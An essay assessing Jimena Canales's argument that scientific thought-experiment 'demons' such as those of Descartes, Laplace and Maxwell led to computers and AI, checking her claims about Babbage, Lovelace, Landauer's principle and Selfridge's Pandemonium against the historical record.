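# Jimena Canales on intelligent machines as the demons of modern science

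## What Canales means by a demon in science, 2012–2020

Jimena Canales is a Mexican-American historian of science. She took a first degree in engineering physics at the Tecnológico de Monterrey and then, according to Big Think's *Jimena Canales*, a master's degree and a doctorate in the history of science at Harvard. In *Bedeviled: A Shadow History of Demons in Science* (2020), she argues that scientists have often made progress by imagining beings with powers that people lack. Scientists call these beings demons, use them to work out what the laws of nature allow, and sometimes build machines that copy their powers. Canales counts computers and artificial intelligence as part of this history.

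Most scientific demons come from thought experiments, which are imagined experiments used to work out what a theory implies. Readers who worry about AI may think of a more recent imagined being, a superintelligence, which is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Canales writes about computers and artificial intelligence but does not discuss superintelligence under that name, so adding it to her list is the reader's own inference.

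Scientists used the word "demon" long before Canales studied it. In *Playing with demons*, an essay for the online magazine Engelsberg Ideas, she quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of demons in science as "notional entities having special abilities, used in scientific thought experiments". Each is customarily named after the scientist who thought of it. Her own definition, which she developed over several years, adds requirements to the dictionary's.

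### Demons as servants

An early version of Canales's idea of a demon appears in *Little Helpers. About Demons, Angels and Other Servants* (Canales and Krajewski 2012), which she wrote with Markus Krajewski, a media scholar then at the Bauhaus University in Weimar. The article begins with Georg Conrad Horst, a church councillor in Hesse, who in 1821 described a demon as the medium behind any phenomenon that goes "against the usual order of things". It then turns to the Greek *daimon*, which could be a good or bad deity in the *Iliad* and which Greek writers placed between gods and mortals as a go-between. Demons got their bad reputation later, from Plato's pupil Xenocrates, who reserved the good qualities for true gods. Angels are also go-betweens, but they deliver their messages unaltered, while demons may tamper with them.

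The article is mainly about who does the work. In a thought experiment, the demon does the jobs an assistant does in a real laboratory, such as watching the instrument, sorting the samples and opening the valve. Canales and Krajewski point out that historians have tended to overlook both. They also note that demons appear wherever a tiny effort has an enormous effect, as when a railway pointsman moves one lever and sends a train down another line. Such work can pass from one person to another, and then to a machine. In the nineteenth century the master of a bourgeois house left it to a servant to open and close the windows, and by the 1940s a thermostat was regulating the temperature.

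Some of the evidence is thin. Canales and Krajewski treat the resemblance between "demon" and "demonstrator", the early Royal Society's name for its laboratory servant, as a hint. But "demonstrator" comes from the Latin for pointing out and "demon" from the Greek, so the resemblance is a coincidence. The comparison between demon and assistant doesn't need this resemblance, because it depends on what each of them does. Horst's idea that a demon is whatever makes an exception to the usual order became central to the later book.

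### A being that might break a law

Canales defines a demon, in the scientific sense, as whatever "may stump or break" a hypothesis about a law of nature, according to Panfilio, a student journalist who covered a lecture she gave for Columbia University in March 2022. In a video for Big Think, Canales explains that when scientists meet something they do not understand, they suspect a hole in their theory and imagine the unknown cause as a little creature. At first they consider it only "possibly real". The creature is usually very fast, very large or very small. It need not be evil, though it does create imbalances of power. Laplace's all-knowing intellect and Maxwell's tiny sorter of molecules both fit this description.

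By this definition, a demon marks a limit of knowledge and involves a guess about what lies beyond it. A convenient fiction such as a frictionless plane would not qualify, because nobody suspects that frictionless planes exist and undermine mechanics.

In *Bedeviled*, Canales calls the old demons and the new ones "isofunctional" because scientific demons serve the same function as religious ones, though they no longer have horns or names like Beelzebub. In a passage quoted in Raina's 2022 review of the book, she argues that no firm line separates modern from premodern thinking, because none separates knowledge from imagination. She offers the survival of the word "demon" in science as evidence. Her view contradicts the usual account among historians, that seventeenth-century science broke with everything before it.

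The philosopher Heiblum Robles (2021), in *El despertar de la razón produce monstruos*, the most critical of the reviews of Canales, observes that neither Descartes's being nor Laplace's was originally called a demon. Canales acknowledges that Descartes wrote of an "evil genius" and Laplace of an "intelligence", which nobody called a demon until the 1920s. Later scientists revived the word, which had not survived from the age of exorcists into the age of Laplace. Their choice shows that physicists of the 1870s and 1920s found the old word apt, but it is little evidence of how Descartes or Laplace thought. Heiblum Robles also asks whether any creatures started as demons and lost the name. A history that follows the word forward would probably miss them.

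The older and scientific demons may not do "the same work" either. Robert P. Crease, a *Physics World* columnist who teaches a university course on demons that *Bedeviled* inspired, agrees with Canales that both kinds are wily and have superhuman powers. But in *Meet the demons* (2026), he writes that the older demons exploit human weaknesses to change people, while the scientific ones look for weaknesses in nature to change nature. Descartes's deceiver, the demon with which Canales begins, is an awkward case for this distinction because it preys on a person.

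### From an imagined power to a device

Canales describes a sequence that leads from the demon to the machine. Someone faces an unexplained possibility and imagines a being with the power to bring it about. Researchers then ask whether the being would contradict any law they accept and, if so, whether the law is wrong or the being is impossible. Finally, they build experiments and devices, first to understand the power and then to imitate it. She writes in the Engelsberg Ideas essay that the demons then "stop being merely hypothetical".

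Canales's opening example is Descartes's demon. In the *Meditations* of 1641, Descartes imagined a deceiver who could replace everything he perceived with an illusion, and he looked for beliefs that even this deceiver could not undermine. Crease (2022), in *Demons to think with*, gives the usual account. The demon cannot make a careful thinker believe "I do not exist", and from that certainty Descartes recovered others until he could trust science again. Canales tells it more loosely in the Big Think video, where she lists two plus three equals five among the things the demon could not touch. In the First Meditation, Descartes allows that arithmetic would survive if he were merely dreaming, but he doubts even his sums once he supposes a sufficiently powerful deceiver.

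Canales calls Descartes's demon "the demon of virtual reality" and writes that it motivates engineers to improve virtual reality and to make deepfakes, synthetic recordings that show people doing or saying things they never did. A headset that fills a person's eyes and ears with an invented scene does, on a small scale, what Descartes feared the demon could do.

It is easy to accept that the illusions engineers build resemble those of Descartes's demon, but much harder to show that Descartes influenced the engineers. Canales does not name, in either the essay or the video, an engineer or laboratory that drew on the *Meditations*. Engineers had plenty of other reasons to build convincing illusions, such as training pilots and selling games. Descartes's influence on philosophers and film-makers is much clearer. Crease traces it through the *Matrix* films, the puzzle of a brain in a vat wired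 to a computer, and David Chalmers's book *Reality+* (2022), which argues that virtual and everyday reality do not differ significantly.

Machines may also have helped to inspire demons. Raina notes that Canales discusses Descartes's familiarity with automata, the mechanical figures of his day. If they helped him imagine a counterfeit world, then a device came before the demon as well as after it. Canales could probably accept such a loop. In a note that Heiblum Robles translates, she rejects the common picture in which imagination comes first, perhaps in science fiction, and science follows decades later. She wants to study imagination as it happens within scientific work. Her three steps are therefore best read as parts of one activity, which can overlap and repeat. This reading makes her history more believable, but it also makes the sequence harder to refute.

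Canales differs from earlier writers on the subject by adding the last step, from imagination to device. Friedel Weinert, whose book *The Demons of Science* (2016) Heiblum Robles compares with hers, treats demons as provocative thought experiments that test whether existing knowledge is coherent. In Weinert's view, they seldom settle anything and add no empirical facts. Heiblum Robles says the word "technology" does not occur in Weinert's book, and much prefers Canales's because it brings technology in. In Descartes's case, however, the step from imagination to device has the least evidence behind it.

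### Sagan, and discoveries nobody imagined

Canales contrasts her account with that of Carl Sagan, the astronomer and populariser, who saw the aim of science as getting rid of false beliefs. "Sagan's view is correct for one aspect of science," she said in the lecture that Panfilio reported. But she thinks correcting errors "pales in comparison" with the way motors, computers, nuclear bombs and virtual reality have changed the world, and that describing science only as the removal of errors leaves out the things it creates.

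That seems fair, and the two views are largely compatible. Someone can hold both that science removes false beliefs about molecules and that it produces engines. Canales needs to show that imagined beings guide that production, but some of her own examples make this harder to show. In the Engelsberg Ideas essay she lists physicists who were surprised by their discoveries: Oersted with the magnetic effects of electric currents, Becquerel with radioactivity, Röntgen with X-rays and Hertz with radio waves. She adds that Einstein did not foresee the release of nuclear energy in his own lifetime.

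Canales names no demon that came before these discoveries, which are some of the largest in modern physics. She answers with Pasteur's remark that luck favours the prepared, and says that scientists' early speculations guide where they look. But the preparation she describes is equipment and materials. Oersted was already working with currents, Becquerel had samples of uranium, and Röntgen had photographic plates in a drawer. These cases support her claim that nobody can predict where science will lead, but not the idea that demons guide research.

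### When the public says "demonic"

Besides using "demon" as a technical term, Canales discusses the wider public's habit of calling new and frightening technology demonic. Panfilio records her examples: the Scottish critic Thomas Carlyle wrote that "the steam demon" drove the machine economy of the Industrial Revolution, others called the atomic bomb a demon of technology, and Elon Musk has used similar words about AI. In the lecture, Canales suggested that provoking this reaction is what all forms of technology have in common. In *Bedeviled* she claims that hardly any world-altering technology has escaped the label.

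A machine that people call demonic need not descend from a demon in a thought experiment. The steam engines Carlyle condemned had been running for generations, and no physicist's demon had preceded them. The order was closer to the reverse, since Maxwell was still largely concerned with steam engines when he thought up his sorting being in 1867, as Canales and Krajewski themselves point out. Examples of people calling machines demonic are therefore not evidence that imagined demons lead to real devices.

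In the lecture, Canales supports the claim with examples but doesn't count anything. To test it, a historian would have to fix a list of technologies in advance, including many that changed little, and search the same newspapers and sermons for each. Without the technologies that changed little, the historian couldn't tell whether the label follows importance or just novelty. The label may also only reflect how much people wrote about a technology. Commentators produced millions of words about steam, and one writer such as Carlyle is enough to put it on the list. "World-altering" is also a judgement made in hindsight, so cases that don't fit the claim can be left out.

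Her Engelsberg Ideas essay supplies some material for such a test. Near the start, she credits science with antiseptics, antibiotics, anaesthesia and vaccines, all of which altered the world, and she quotes nobody who called them demonic. She also quotes Xi Jinping, who told the World Health Organization in January 2020 that "the epidemic is a demon", though an epidemic is not a technology. People seem to use the word when something powerful and poorly understood threatens them, whether or not anyone invented it. This is a reasonable observation about fear, but it is a weaker claim than the one Canales makes about technology.

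### One word for many jobs

Even the technical sense is broad. Heiblum Robles finds more than thirty demons in *Bedeviled* and complains that the catalogue is too short to be complete and too long for its thesis. The philosopher Michael Stuart, in a friendlier 2023 review, also found it hard to see what unites the demons and wished for "a periodic table of demons". Some are characters in thought experiments. Others are metaphors, as when the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu compared the school system to Maxwell's demon because it keeps pupils sorted by the culture they bring from home. Still others personify chance or measure what scientists do not know.

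Crease has since sketched a rough classification of demons into four groups. One-off demons explain a single puzzle, like the little people who, in a psychologist's parody, grind up everyone's pencils at night. Law-governed demons account for a regularity. In one physics textbook, for example, invisible creatures cause friction by pushing back, and oil drowns them. Placeholder demons are names for things that physicists expect to find, such as the massless "Pines' demon", a collective motion of electrons that a team in Illinois detected in 2023. Instructional demons, with Maxwell's as the model, teach physicists how far a law applies. Only this last group clearly meets Canales's condition that a demon should threaten a law. The friction demons obey their law, and the Illinois team found Pines' demon in a material, whereas in Canales's sequence somebody would have built it.

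Reviewers also disagree with Canales about how seriously to take the word "demon". Raina treats it as an analogy that readers should not take literally, and sees the demons as exploratory devices, while Canales says in *Bedeviled* that their function is not primarily metaphorical. Neither believes in demons, so they disagree about whether a physicist could replace the demon with a neutral description and lose nothing. Maxwell at least sometimes thought this was possible, since he also described his being as a valve. The physicist Jerome Rothstein disagreed. In a remark that Heiblum Robles repeats from the book, he recommended demons as a kind of semantic hygiene because they force physicists to drop the jargon and say what is physically happening. If Rothstein was right, demons help physicists reason, which supports Canales against Raina but falls far short of establishing a continuous tradition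 running back to Beelzebub.

Stuart also worries that Canales writes of demons as agents with feelings and goals. In her account, Compton's demon led the physicist Arthur Compton to pursue eugenics, and Laplace's demon "suffered" because of the atomic bombs. Stuart enjoys this style and thinks it copies the way scientists talk, but he warns that it misses how often they are joking and that the demons' "actions" can overshadow those of the scientists. His warning applies to her sentence about virtual reality, in which Descartes's demon motivates engineers to create deepfakes. A historian would normally name a person instead of the demon, and give a date, an employer and a reason.

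## Laplace's all-knowing intellect and Babbage's calculating machines, 1773–1843

In her 2023 essay for the magazine Letras Libres, *El demonio que inspiró la invención de las computadoras* ("The demon that inspired the invention of computers"), Canales argues that Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, took his inspiration from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace had imagined an intelligence, Canales's second demon, that could calculate the position of every particle in the universe at any time. In her Engelsberg Ideas essay, Canales calls this being "a blueprint for one of the first computers". Babbage left dated accounts of his work, so a historian can check this claim much more closely than her claim about virtual reality, where she names no engineer who learned from Descartes's demon.

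### What Laplace wrote

Laplace first described his all-knowing intellect in a paper on finite differences, the mathematics of quantities that change in steps. He read it to the Paris Academy of Sciences in early 1773, and it appeared in print in 1776. He wrote that an intelligence that grasped the state of everything in the universe at one instant could work out all positions and motions at any past or future time. He returned to the idea in more detail in 1814, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (translated 1902). There he wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for an intelligence that knew the forces acting in nature and the situation of every object, and was vast enough "to submit these data to analysis".

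Canales places Laplace's "intelligence" in the years of the French Revolution, but later in the same essay she dates it to 1773, sixteen years before the Revolution began.

The reasoning is ordinary mechanics. Suppose a ball is 15 metres above the ground and rising at 10 metres per second. If we ignore air resistance and take gravity to reduce its upward speed by 10 metres per second every second, its height after *t* seconds is 15 + 10*t* − 5*t*² metres. After one second the ball stops rising, at 20 metres, and after three it hits the ground. The formula also gives the ball's past positions. At *t* = −1 the height is zero, so the ball left the ground one second ago.

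The height alone would not have been enough to predict when the ball would land. A ball at 15 metres could also be falling at 10 metres per second, and it would then land after one second instead of three. The formula also fails before the throw and after the landing, because it leaves out the forces from the hand and the ground.

Laplace's intelligence needs three numbers for every particle's position, three for its velocity, and the laws for every force. It has to solve the equations for all the particles together, because each particle's path depends on where the others are. Three particles form three interacting pairs, and a thousand form 499,500.

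Astronomers had managed a small part of this, and Laplace's example is Halley's comet. Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its orbit, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun around the beginning of April 1759. Laplace writes that observation verified this prediction, though the comet passed on 13 March. He was sure that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and that the only difference "comes from our ignorance".

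### Why a book on probability needed an all-knowing being

Both descriptions introduce work on probability. Laplace used a being that is never uncertain to explain what a probability is. If exact laws fix every event, chance is not a force in nature, and a probability can only describe what somebody doesn't know. An observer who knew the ball's height and speed, but not whether it was rising or falling, would have to treat a landing in one second and a landing in three as equally likely, even though the laws already fix which one will happen.

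Laplace makes the same point with three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white ones. For someone who doesn't know which is which, the probability of drawing a black ball from urn C is one third. It rises to one half if they learn that urn A holds white balls, and to certainty if they learn that urn B does too, although the contents of urn C haven't changed. The intelligence would always be in the position of someone who knows about A and B, so it would have no use for the theory of probability. In 1773 Laplace wrote that we owe this theory to the weakness of the human mind.

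Laplace could also make the argument without the all-knowing intellect. In the tenth of his *Leçons de mathématiques données à l'École Normale en 1795*, which he later expanded into the *Essay*, he goes straight from the claim that chance expresses our ignorance to the story of the comet. Raina and Canales disagree about whether a neutral description could replace a demon. This case favours Raina, because the argument works without the intellect, which only makes it more vivid.

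Laplace wrote that all our efforts to find the truth lead the human mind towards the intelligence he imagined, but that the mind "will always remain infinitely removed" from it. He did not present it as something to build. Canales emphasizes the progress towards it rather than the remaining distance. In her account, the obstacle seemed merely practical, and the search for the demon motivated ever more powerful calculating machines, first with gears and later with vacuum tubes and microchips. An engineer might have read Laplace this way, but only by overlooking his claim that the distance would always be infinite.

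### Babbage's library of air

Babbage knew the passage and used it in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise*, a work of theology that he published in 1837 and revised in 1838. The Cambridge philosopher William Whewell had written that mathematicians could not help in reasoning about the first cause of the universe, and Babbage wrote his book to comment on that remark, according to 19th Century Science's *The Bridgewater Treatises*.

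In the ninth chapter, *On the permanent Impression of our Words and Actions on the Globe we inhabit*, Babbage argues that no motion ever disappears. A spoken word pushes the air near the speaker, which pushes more air, and in less than twenty hours every atom of the atmosphere is moving slightly differently. He therefore calls the air "one vast library" of everything people have ever said, and argues that the sea holds a similar record of every ship's track.

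People cannot read this library, so Babbage imagines a being with unlimited knowledge of mathematics who can. If this being knew the original condition of every atom and every cause acting on them, it could predict the whole future of the atmosphere. If it later found an atom out of place, it would know that some new cause had acted, and could calculate when and where. Babbage ranks it far above "our race" but "immeasurably below even our conception of infinite intelligence". By "our race" he means humanity, though Canales describes the being as "racially" superior to humans.

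Canales also says that Babbage made stronger claims for the being's powers in the second edition. But the atmosphere's future is already open to absolute prediction in the first edition, and the larger change is a new passage about an enslaved man thrown into the sea to lighten a ship so that its master could escape the law. According to Canales, Babbage read a newspaper report about the *Adalia*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown more than 150 people overboard during a chase, and then asked how a scientist might bring such a captain to justice. But Babbage says in a footnote that an earlier description of the trade had prompted the passage, and that the ink was "scarcely dry" when he noticed the report.

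Canales also says that Babbage explained how to create an engine for processing such revealing numbers, and that he thought Europe's moral conscience depended on such technology. But Babbage's chapter describes no engine and no plan for catching anybody. The evidence it describes is for the Last Judgement, and no human court could use it. The dead man will need no living witness "at the last great day of human account", and the air will still hold the captain's order after humanity has disappeared.

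### Did Laplace's being inspire the engine?

Babbage began work on his Difference Engine about ten years earlier than Canales says. In her Letras Libres essay, she writes that an English translation of Laplace's *Celestial Mechanics* appeared in 1831 and that Babbage, inspired by Laplace's ideas, then lost no time in trying to build the engine. According to Collier and MacLachlan's *Charles Babbage And the Engines of Perfection*, Babbage and his friend John Herschel were working through calculations late in 1821 and finding more and more errors, when Babbage wished that a steam engine could do the job. By June 1822 he had a small working model. According to a caption in his memoir, *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher*, construction of the full machine began in 1823, one portion was assembled in 1833, and construction ended in 1842.

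The 1831 translation is also the wrong book, because Mary Somerville was working from Laplace's astronomy, and he described the intelligence in his writings on probability. Babbage didn't need a translator, since he and Herschel had themselves translated a French textbook by Lacroix. MacTutor's *Charles Babbage on Laplace, Fourier and Biot* reprints his recollection of visiting Laplace with Herschel. doc.surf's *Charles Babbage* dates their trip to Paris to 1819 and adds that Laplace recommended Babbage for a professorship in Edinburgh that year. Babbage could easily have read about the intelligence before he thought of the engine, so Canales's case would be stronger if she dropped the 1831 date.

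Babbage designed the Difference Engine because he wanted reliable tables. Astronomers and navigators depended on printed tables of numbers, and both the people who calculated them and the people who set the type made mistakes. The machine was to produce tables by repeated addition. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences grow by 2 each time. To get the next square, the machine adds 2 to 7 to make 9, then adds 9 to 16 to make 25. It never has to multiply, and it prints the results itself, so typesetters can't introduce errors. Laplace's paper of 1773 is about the mathematics of such differences, so he and Babbage shared a subject, but an engineer can build this machine without thinking about an all-knowing being.

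Three pages before his extract from Laplace, Babbage says that in about 1821 he undertook "an engine for calculating and printing mathematical and astronomical tables". Today in Science History reproduces the passage from page 186 of the book's second edition.

The clearest evidence of influence is that the machine shaped Babbage's philosophy. In the second chapter, which Cambridge University Press reprinted as *Excerpt from the Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (2010), Babbage writes that thinking about the engine had "greatly enlarged" his views on the laws of nature. He asks the reader to watch the engine count upwards by ones for a very long time. Once the reader is certain of the rule, the machine shows an unexpected number, as its maker had arranged from the start. Babbage thought miracles might likewise be rare results of a law that nobody had fully understood. In *Appendix Notes C and D*,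 straight after the extract from Laplace, he repeats that work on the engine had impressed this view on him. By then he had been working on calculating machines for about fifteen years. He used Laplace's being in a later interpretation of nature, and there is no evidence in the record that it was his reason for building the machines.

*Automatic Computation*, a study of Babbage's methods, cautions that errors in tables plausibly prompted him to start, but historians have turned that first stimulus into a lifelong motive, and Babbage said little about his intentions. Canales could therefore still be right about the Analytical Engine, the programmable machine he began to design in 1834, which is much closer to a modern computer. She quotes Babbage's 1835 letter to the Brussels academy, in which he is astonished at the power he has given the machine. The letter goes on to mention a hundred variables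 of twenty-five figures each, and she cites nothing from those years that links the design to Laplace's being. Crease also says that the being inspired Babbage's computers, but he was drawing on *Bedeviled*, so his statement isn't independent evidence.

Another possible motive comes from the factory. According to Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation*, Babbage introduced automatic computing in a chapter on the division of labour in his book about manufacturing. His model was Gaspard de Prony, who had produced enormous mathematical tables in France by having a few mathematicians plan the work and many people with little training add and subtract. If people with little training could do the arithmetic, perhaps a machine could too. This motive fits the 2012 article by Canales and Krajewski, in which work passes from servants to devices, much better than it fits the story about Laplace.

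### Darwin's breeder and Lovelace's notes

Charles Darwin regularly attended Babbage's parties, and Canales thinks he picked up Laplace's ideas there. In early drafts of his theory, Darwin imagined a being far wiser than humans, though not God, who selected useful variations over thousands of years. If hares became common, this being might foresee that a dog would do better with longer legs and sharper sight, and so produce a greyhound.

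Darwin's being resembles Babbage's in that both stand between humanity and God, like the Greek *daimon*. But unlike Laplace's intelligence, which only knows things, Darwin's being intervenes, and Darwin compares it with the farmers who were already breeding dogs and cattle. He later argued that the struggle for life selects without any foresight. Canales shows that Darwin knew Babbage, but she quotes nothing in which he mentions Laplace.

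Ada Lovelace's link to Laplace is much firmer, because Somerville taught her, introduced her to Laplace's work and took her to see Babbage's machines. Lovelace translated an article on the Analytical Engine by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea and added her own long notes. Canales dates the translation to 1842, the year of Menabrea's original, but it came out in 1843. According to Canales, Lovelace denied that the engine was a "thinking being" and was then amazed by the possibility of a "thinking or reasoning machine".

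The first phrase is Menabrea's. The second is Lovelace's, but she uses it to say that nobody on record had considered anything like the Analytical Engine a practical possibility, any more than a thinking machine. Lovelace, who knew both Laplace's work and the engine well, writes in the last of her notes that the engine can do whatever people know how to order it to do, but that it originates nothing and cannot anticipate truths.

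### Serving the demon by keeping appointments

Canales ends her essay by saying that Laplace's demon now lives among us as calculators and computers, though not exactly as he imagined it. She writes that we help its cause when we use these machines and whenever we act predictably, by carrying out a plan, repeating a custom or entering an appointment in a calendar.

Laplace's intelligence could calculate a whim as easily as a routine, since Laplace held that even the freest will never acts without a motive. Regular behavior helps only weaker predictors. For example, someone who sees a colleague's dental appointment in a shared calendar can predict where she will be at that time without knowing anything about her atoms. The prediction will probably come true because she intends to keep the appointment, whereas a comet's return doesn't depend on any intention.

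Canales's remark makes more sense if it is about this kind of prediction, which is partly a social practice. People make themselves regular so that others can plan around them, and their behavior is then easy to predict with a computer that stores the calendar. "Serving a demon" seems a harsh name for keeping a promise, though it fits better when whoever makes the predictions uses them against the people who are predictable. Rites and customs are also much older than Laplace, so the description would apply to people who lived long before he imagined his demon.

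Some institutions don't need individuals to be predictable. Laplace's *Essay* has chapters on tables of mortality, on marriages and on institutions that depend on the probability of events. A life insurer cannot predict which customers will die next year, but with enough customers it can estimate how many will. Canales credits Laplace with founding this statistical study of society. Both the insurer and the shop that uses a computer to forecast its customers' purchases rely on the theory of probability, which Laplace's all-knowing intelligence would never need.

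## From Maxwell's sorting demon to programs called demons, 1867–1980s

An insurer that can estimate how many customers will die next year may also want to choose its customers. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Canales quotes in her Engelsberg Ideas essay, compares an insurer that does this to Maxwell's demon, which sorts molecules at a door between two chambers of gas. The insurer accepts people who are cheap to insure and rejects the others. It makes a reliable profit, and the rest of society bears the risk it has refused.

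Laplace's intelligence only predicts what will happen, while Maxwell's demon acts on the world. Canales calls it "more dangerous than Descartes' demon", in a phrase Crease quotes, because it changes nature directly and doesn't have to deceive anybody. It also needs to know much less than Laplace's intelligence, since it only has to judge the molecules about to reach its door.

### The door between two chambers

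The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell described an imaginary being in a letter to Peter Guthrie Tait in December 1867, and in print in his *Theory of Heat* in 1871. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, named it a demon in 1874. Maxwell imagined a container of gas divided by a wall with a small hole in it. The two chambers, A and B, start at the same temperature. Temperature depends on the average energy of the molecules' motion, and in each chamber some molecules move faster than average and others more slowly. The demon opens the hole when a fast molecule approaches from A or a slow one from B, and otherwise keeps it shut. B gradually becomes hotter and A colder, and an engine could run on the difference.

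A refrigerator also makes one place colder and another warmer, but it uses electricity. The demon seems to need no energy if its door has no weight or friction. That would contradict the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists often state this law in terms of entropy, which measures how many arrangements of the molecules would look the same from outside. A well-mixed gas has far more such arrangements than a gas with its fast molecules on one side. Under the second law, the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, but the demon appears to decrease it.

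Maxwell wanted to show that the second law of thermodynamics is a matter of probability. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half of a box, ten molecules will all be in the left half about once in every 1,024 checks, which a patient observer might see. For a hundred molecules, it will happen about once in 10³⁰ checks, and a real box of gas holds vastly more than a hundred. So nobody sees a gas sort itself, although the laws of motion allow it.

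In a later note to Tait, Maxwell compared his being to a valve, meaning a less intelligent demon that creates a difference in pressure by letting molecules through in one direction only. In 1912 the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski explained why the valve would fail. Heat would shake any flap light enough for a single molecule to push open, so the flap would let molecules back through as often as it let them in. A successful demon would have to find out what the molecules were doing and respond.

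### The cost of erasing a record

In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worked out how much a demon could gain from a single piece of information. He imagined a box with only one molecule in it, at temperature *T*. The demon slides a partition into the middle and checks which half the molecule is in. The answer is one bit, a choice between two equal possibilities. The demon then lets the molecule push the partition into the empty half, while heat from the surroundings keeps the temperature steady. One molecule in a volume *V* exerts a pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Adding up the work as the volume doubles gives

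*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V* = *kT* ln 2.

The molecule can now move through the whole box again, and the demon has turned heat into work. The second law can hold only if the demon expends at least as much work somewhere else. Szilard thought it did this when it made the measurement.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, identified a different thermodynamic requirement, that erasing memory must release heat. Erasing a bit takes the memory from two possible states to one. This lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy by absorbing at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

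Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett applied this to the demon in 1982. He argued that measurement requires no minimum amount of energy, but that the demon has to record each result. With a blank memory of a million bits, the demon could gain about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules before it ran out of space. To continue, it would have to erase the memory, which would use at least as much energy as it had gained.

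In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues erased a bit stored in the position of a microscopic bead. The heat released approached *kT* ln 2 as they slowed the erasure. Whether erasure explains the demon's failure is more controversial. The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton argued in the late 1990s that a demon that obeys the second law obviously can't break it, with or without a theory of information. If the demon might not obey the law, they argued, nobody can assume that a limit derived from that law applies to it. Bennett accepted in 2003 that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but still found it useful for explaining where the demon must release heat.

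This is better support for Canales than Babbage's engines were. Physicists argued about an imagined being for more than a century, and what they learned applies to every computer. But Landauer started from the heat that computers produce, and Bennett made the full connection to the demon two decades later. Canales also lists headlines announcing that scientists have built the demon, including one about a Scottish team. In 2007 chemists in Edinburgh did make a molecule that could sort as the demon does, but it was powered by light. The demon would have broken a law of physics because it sorted without a source of energy.

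### Wiener's two devils

In *Cybernetics* (1948), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener brought the demon into the study of feedback control, in which a device measures the result of one action and uses it to adjust the next. The demon, too, has to receive information before it can act. Wiener argued that whatever carries this information also disturbs the demon, until it can no longer tell fast molecules from slow ones. But that might take a long time, and he suggested that enzymes, which speed up reactions in living cells, could be temporary demons. The suggestion now looks weak, because an ordinary enzyme speeds up a reaction in both directions and doesn't change its equilibrium.

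Wiener's second use of demons, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), was to distinguish two kinds of opponent. He contrasted the devil of St Augustine, which is disorder, with the devil of the Manichaeans, which bluffs and changes its tactics. A radio engineer filtering out static faces the first, and one whose signal an enemy is trying to jam faces the second. Wiener thought nature was only ever the first kind, so scientists could rely on it not to cheat.

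Oliver Selfridge, one of Wiener's students, worked on the jamming problem. In 2006 he told Husbands, in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, that his group at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built the first radio system that spread its signal over a wide band, which made it hard to jam. He also worked on getting computers to recognise patterns, and he used demons in that work.

### Pandemonium, layer by layer

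In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) proposed a program that could teach itself to recognise patterns that nobody can fully specify in advance. He had presented it the year before at a conference in Teddington, near London. The name comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where Pandemonium is the palace of the devils. In *Historical remarks on demons and other AI constructs*, Sowa (1988) says that this was the first use of "demon" in artificial intelligence, and that Selfridge developed the system to read hand-keyed Morse code, in which the lengths of dots and dashes vary. Textbooks usually explain the system with printed letters.

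Each demon is a small program, and the demons form four layers:

- Data demons store the image and pass it on.
- Feature demons, which Selfridge called computational demons, each measure how strongly one feature is present, such as a horizontal bar.
- Letter demons, which he called cognitive demons, each stand for one letter. A letter demon multiplies every feature's score by a weight, which says how much that feature counts for its letter, and adds up the results. The total is how loudly it "shouts".
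- The decision demon picks the loudest shout.

Suppose that someone draws an A with a clear crossbar, a fairly sharp point at the top and sides that are only slightly parallel. The demons for A and H would then do these sums:

| Feature | Score | Weight for A | Adds to A | Weight for H | Adds to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbar | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Parallel uprights | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
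| Apex | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.35 | | 0.86 |

A wins. The crossbar adds the same amount to both totals, so the other two features decide the matter.

The program learns its weights by trial and error, with a person telling it the right answers. Suppose a sloppier A scores 1 for the crossbar, 0.6 for parallel uprights and 0.5 for the apex. The total is 1.01 for A and 1.04 for H, so the program wrongly answers H. If it raises A's weight for the apex from 0.9 to 1.0, the total for A becomes 1.06 and it correctly answers A. The program tries small changes like this and keeps those that improve its results over many examples, a method called hill climbing.

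Selfridge also wanted the program to find better features. It would rate each feature demon by the size of the weights that the letter demons gave it, discard those with low ratings, and make new ones by randomly altering a successful feature demon or combining two of them. The picture of separate demons matches the engineering here, because a programmer can replace one feature demon without rewriting the rest. Selfridge wrote that a set of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once.

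### The same sums without demons

Canales claims that demons like these drove artificial intelligence forward. We can test this by looking at similar work by people who didn't use the word. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young mathematician Walter Pitts showed that networks of simplified neurons that either fire or don't could carry out logical operations. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built on this tradition with the perceptron, a machine that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and gives one answer if the total passes a threshold and another if it doesn't. When it makes a mistake, a simple rule changes the weights. Rosenblatt spoke at the same Teddington conference as Selfridge, and his machine did essentially the arithmetic in the table, but he didn't call its parts demons.

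The perceptron had a stronger learning rule than Pandemonium's hill climbing, which can get stuck. If some set of weights can separate the examples perfectly, the perceptron's rule will find one. But Pandemonium was also meant to change its feature detectors, while Rosenblatt's basic machine kept them fixed and learned only how to weigh them.

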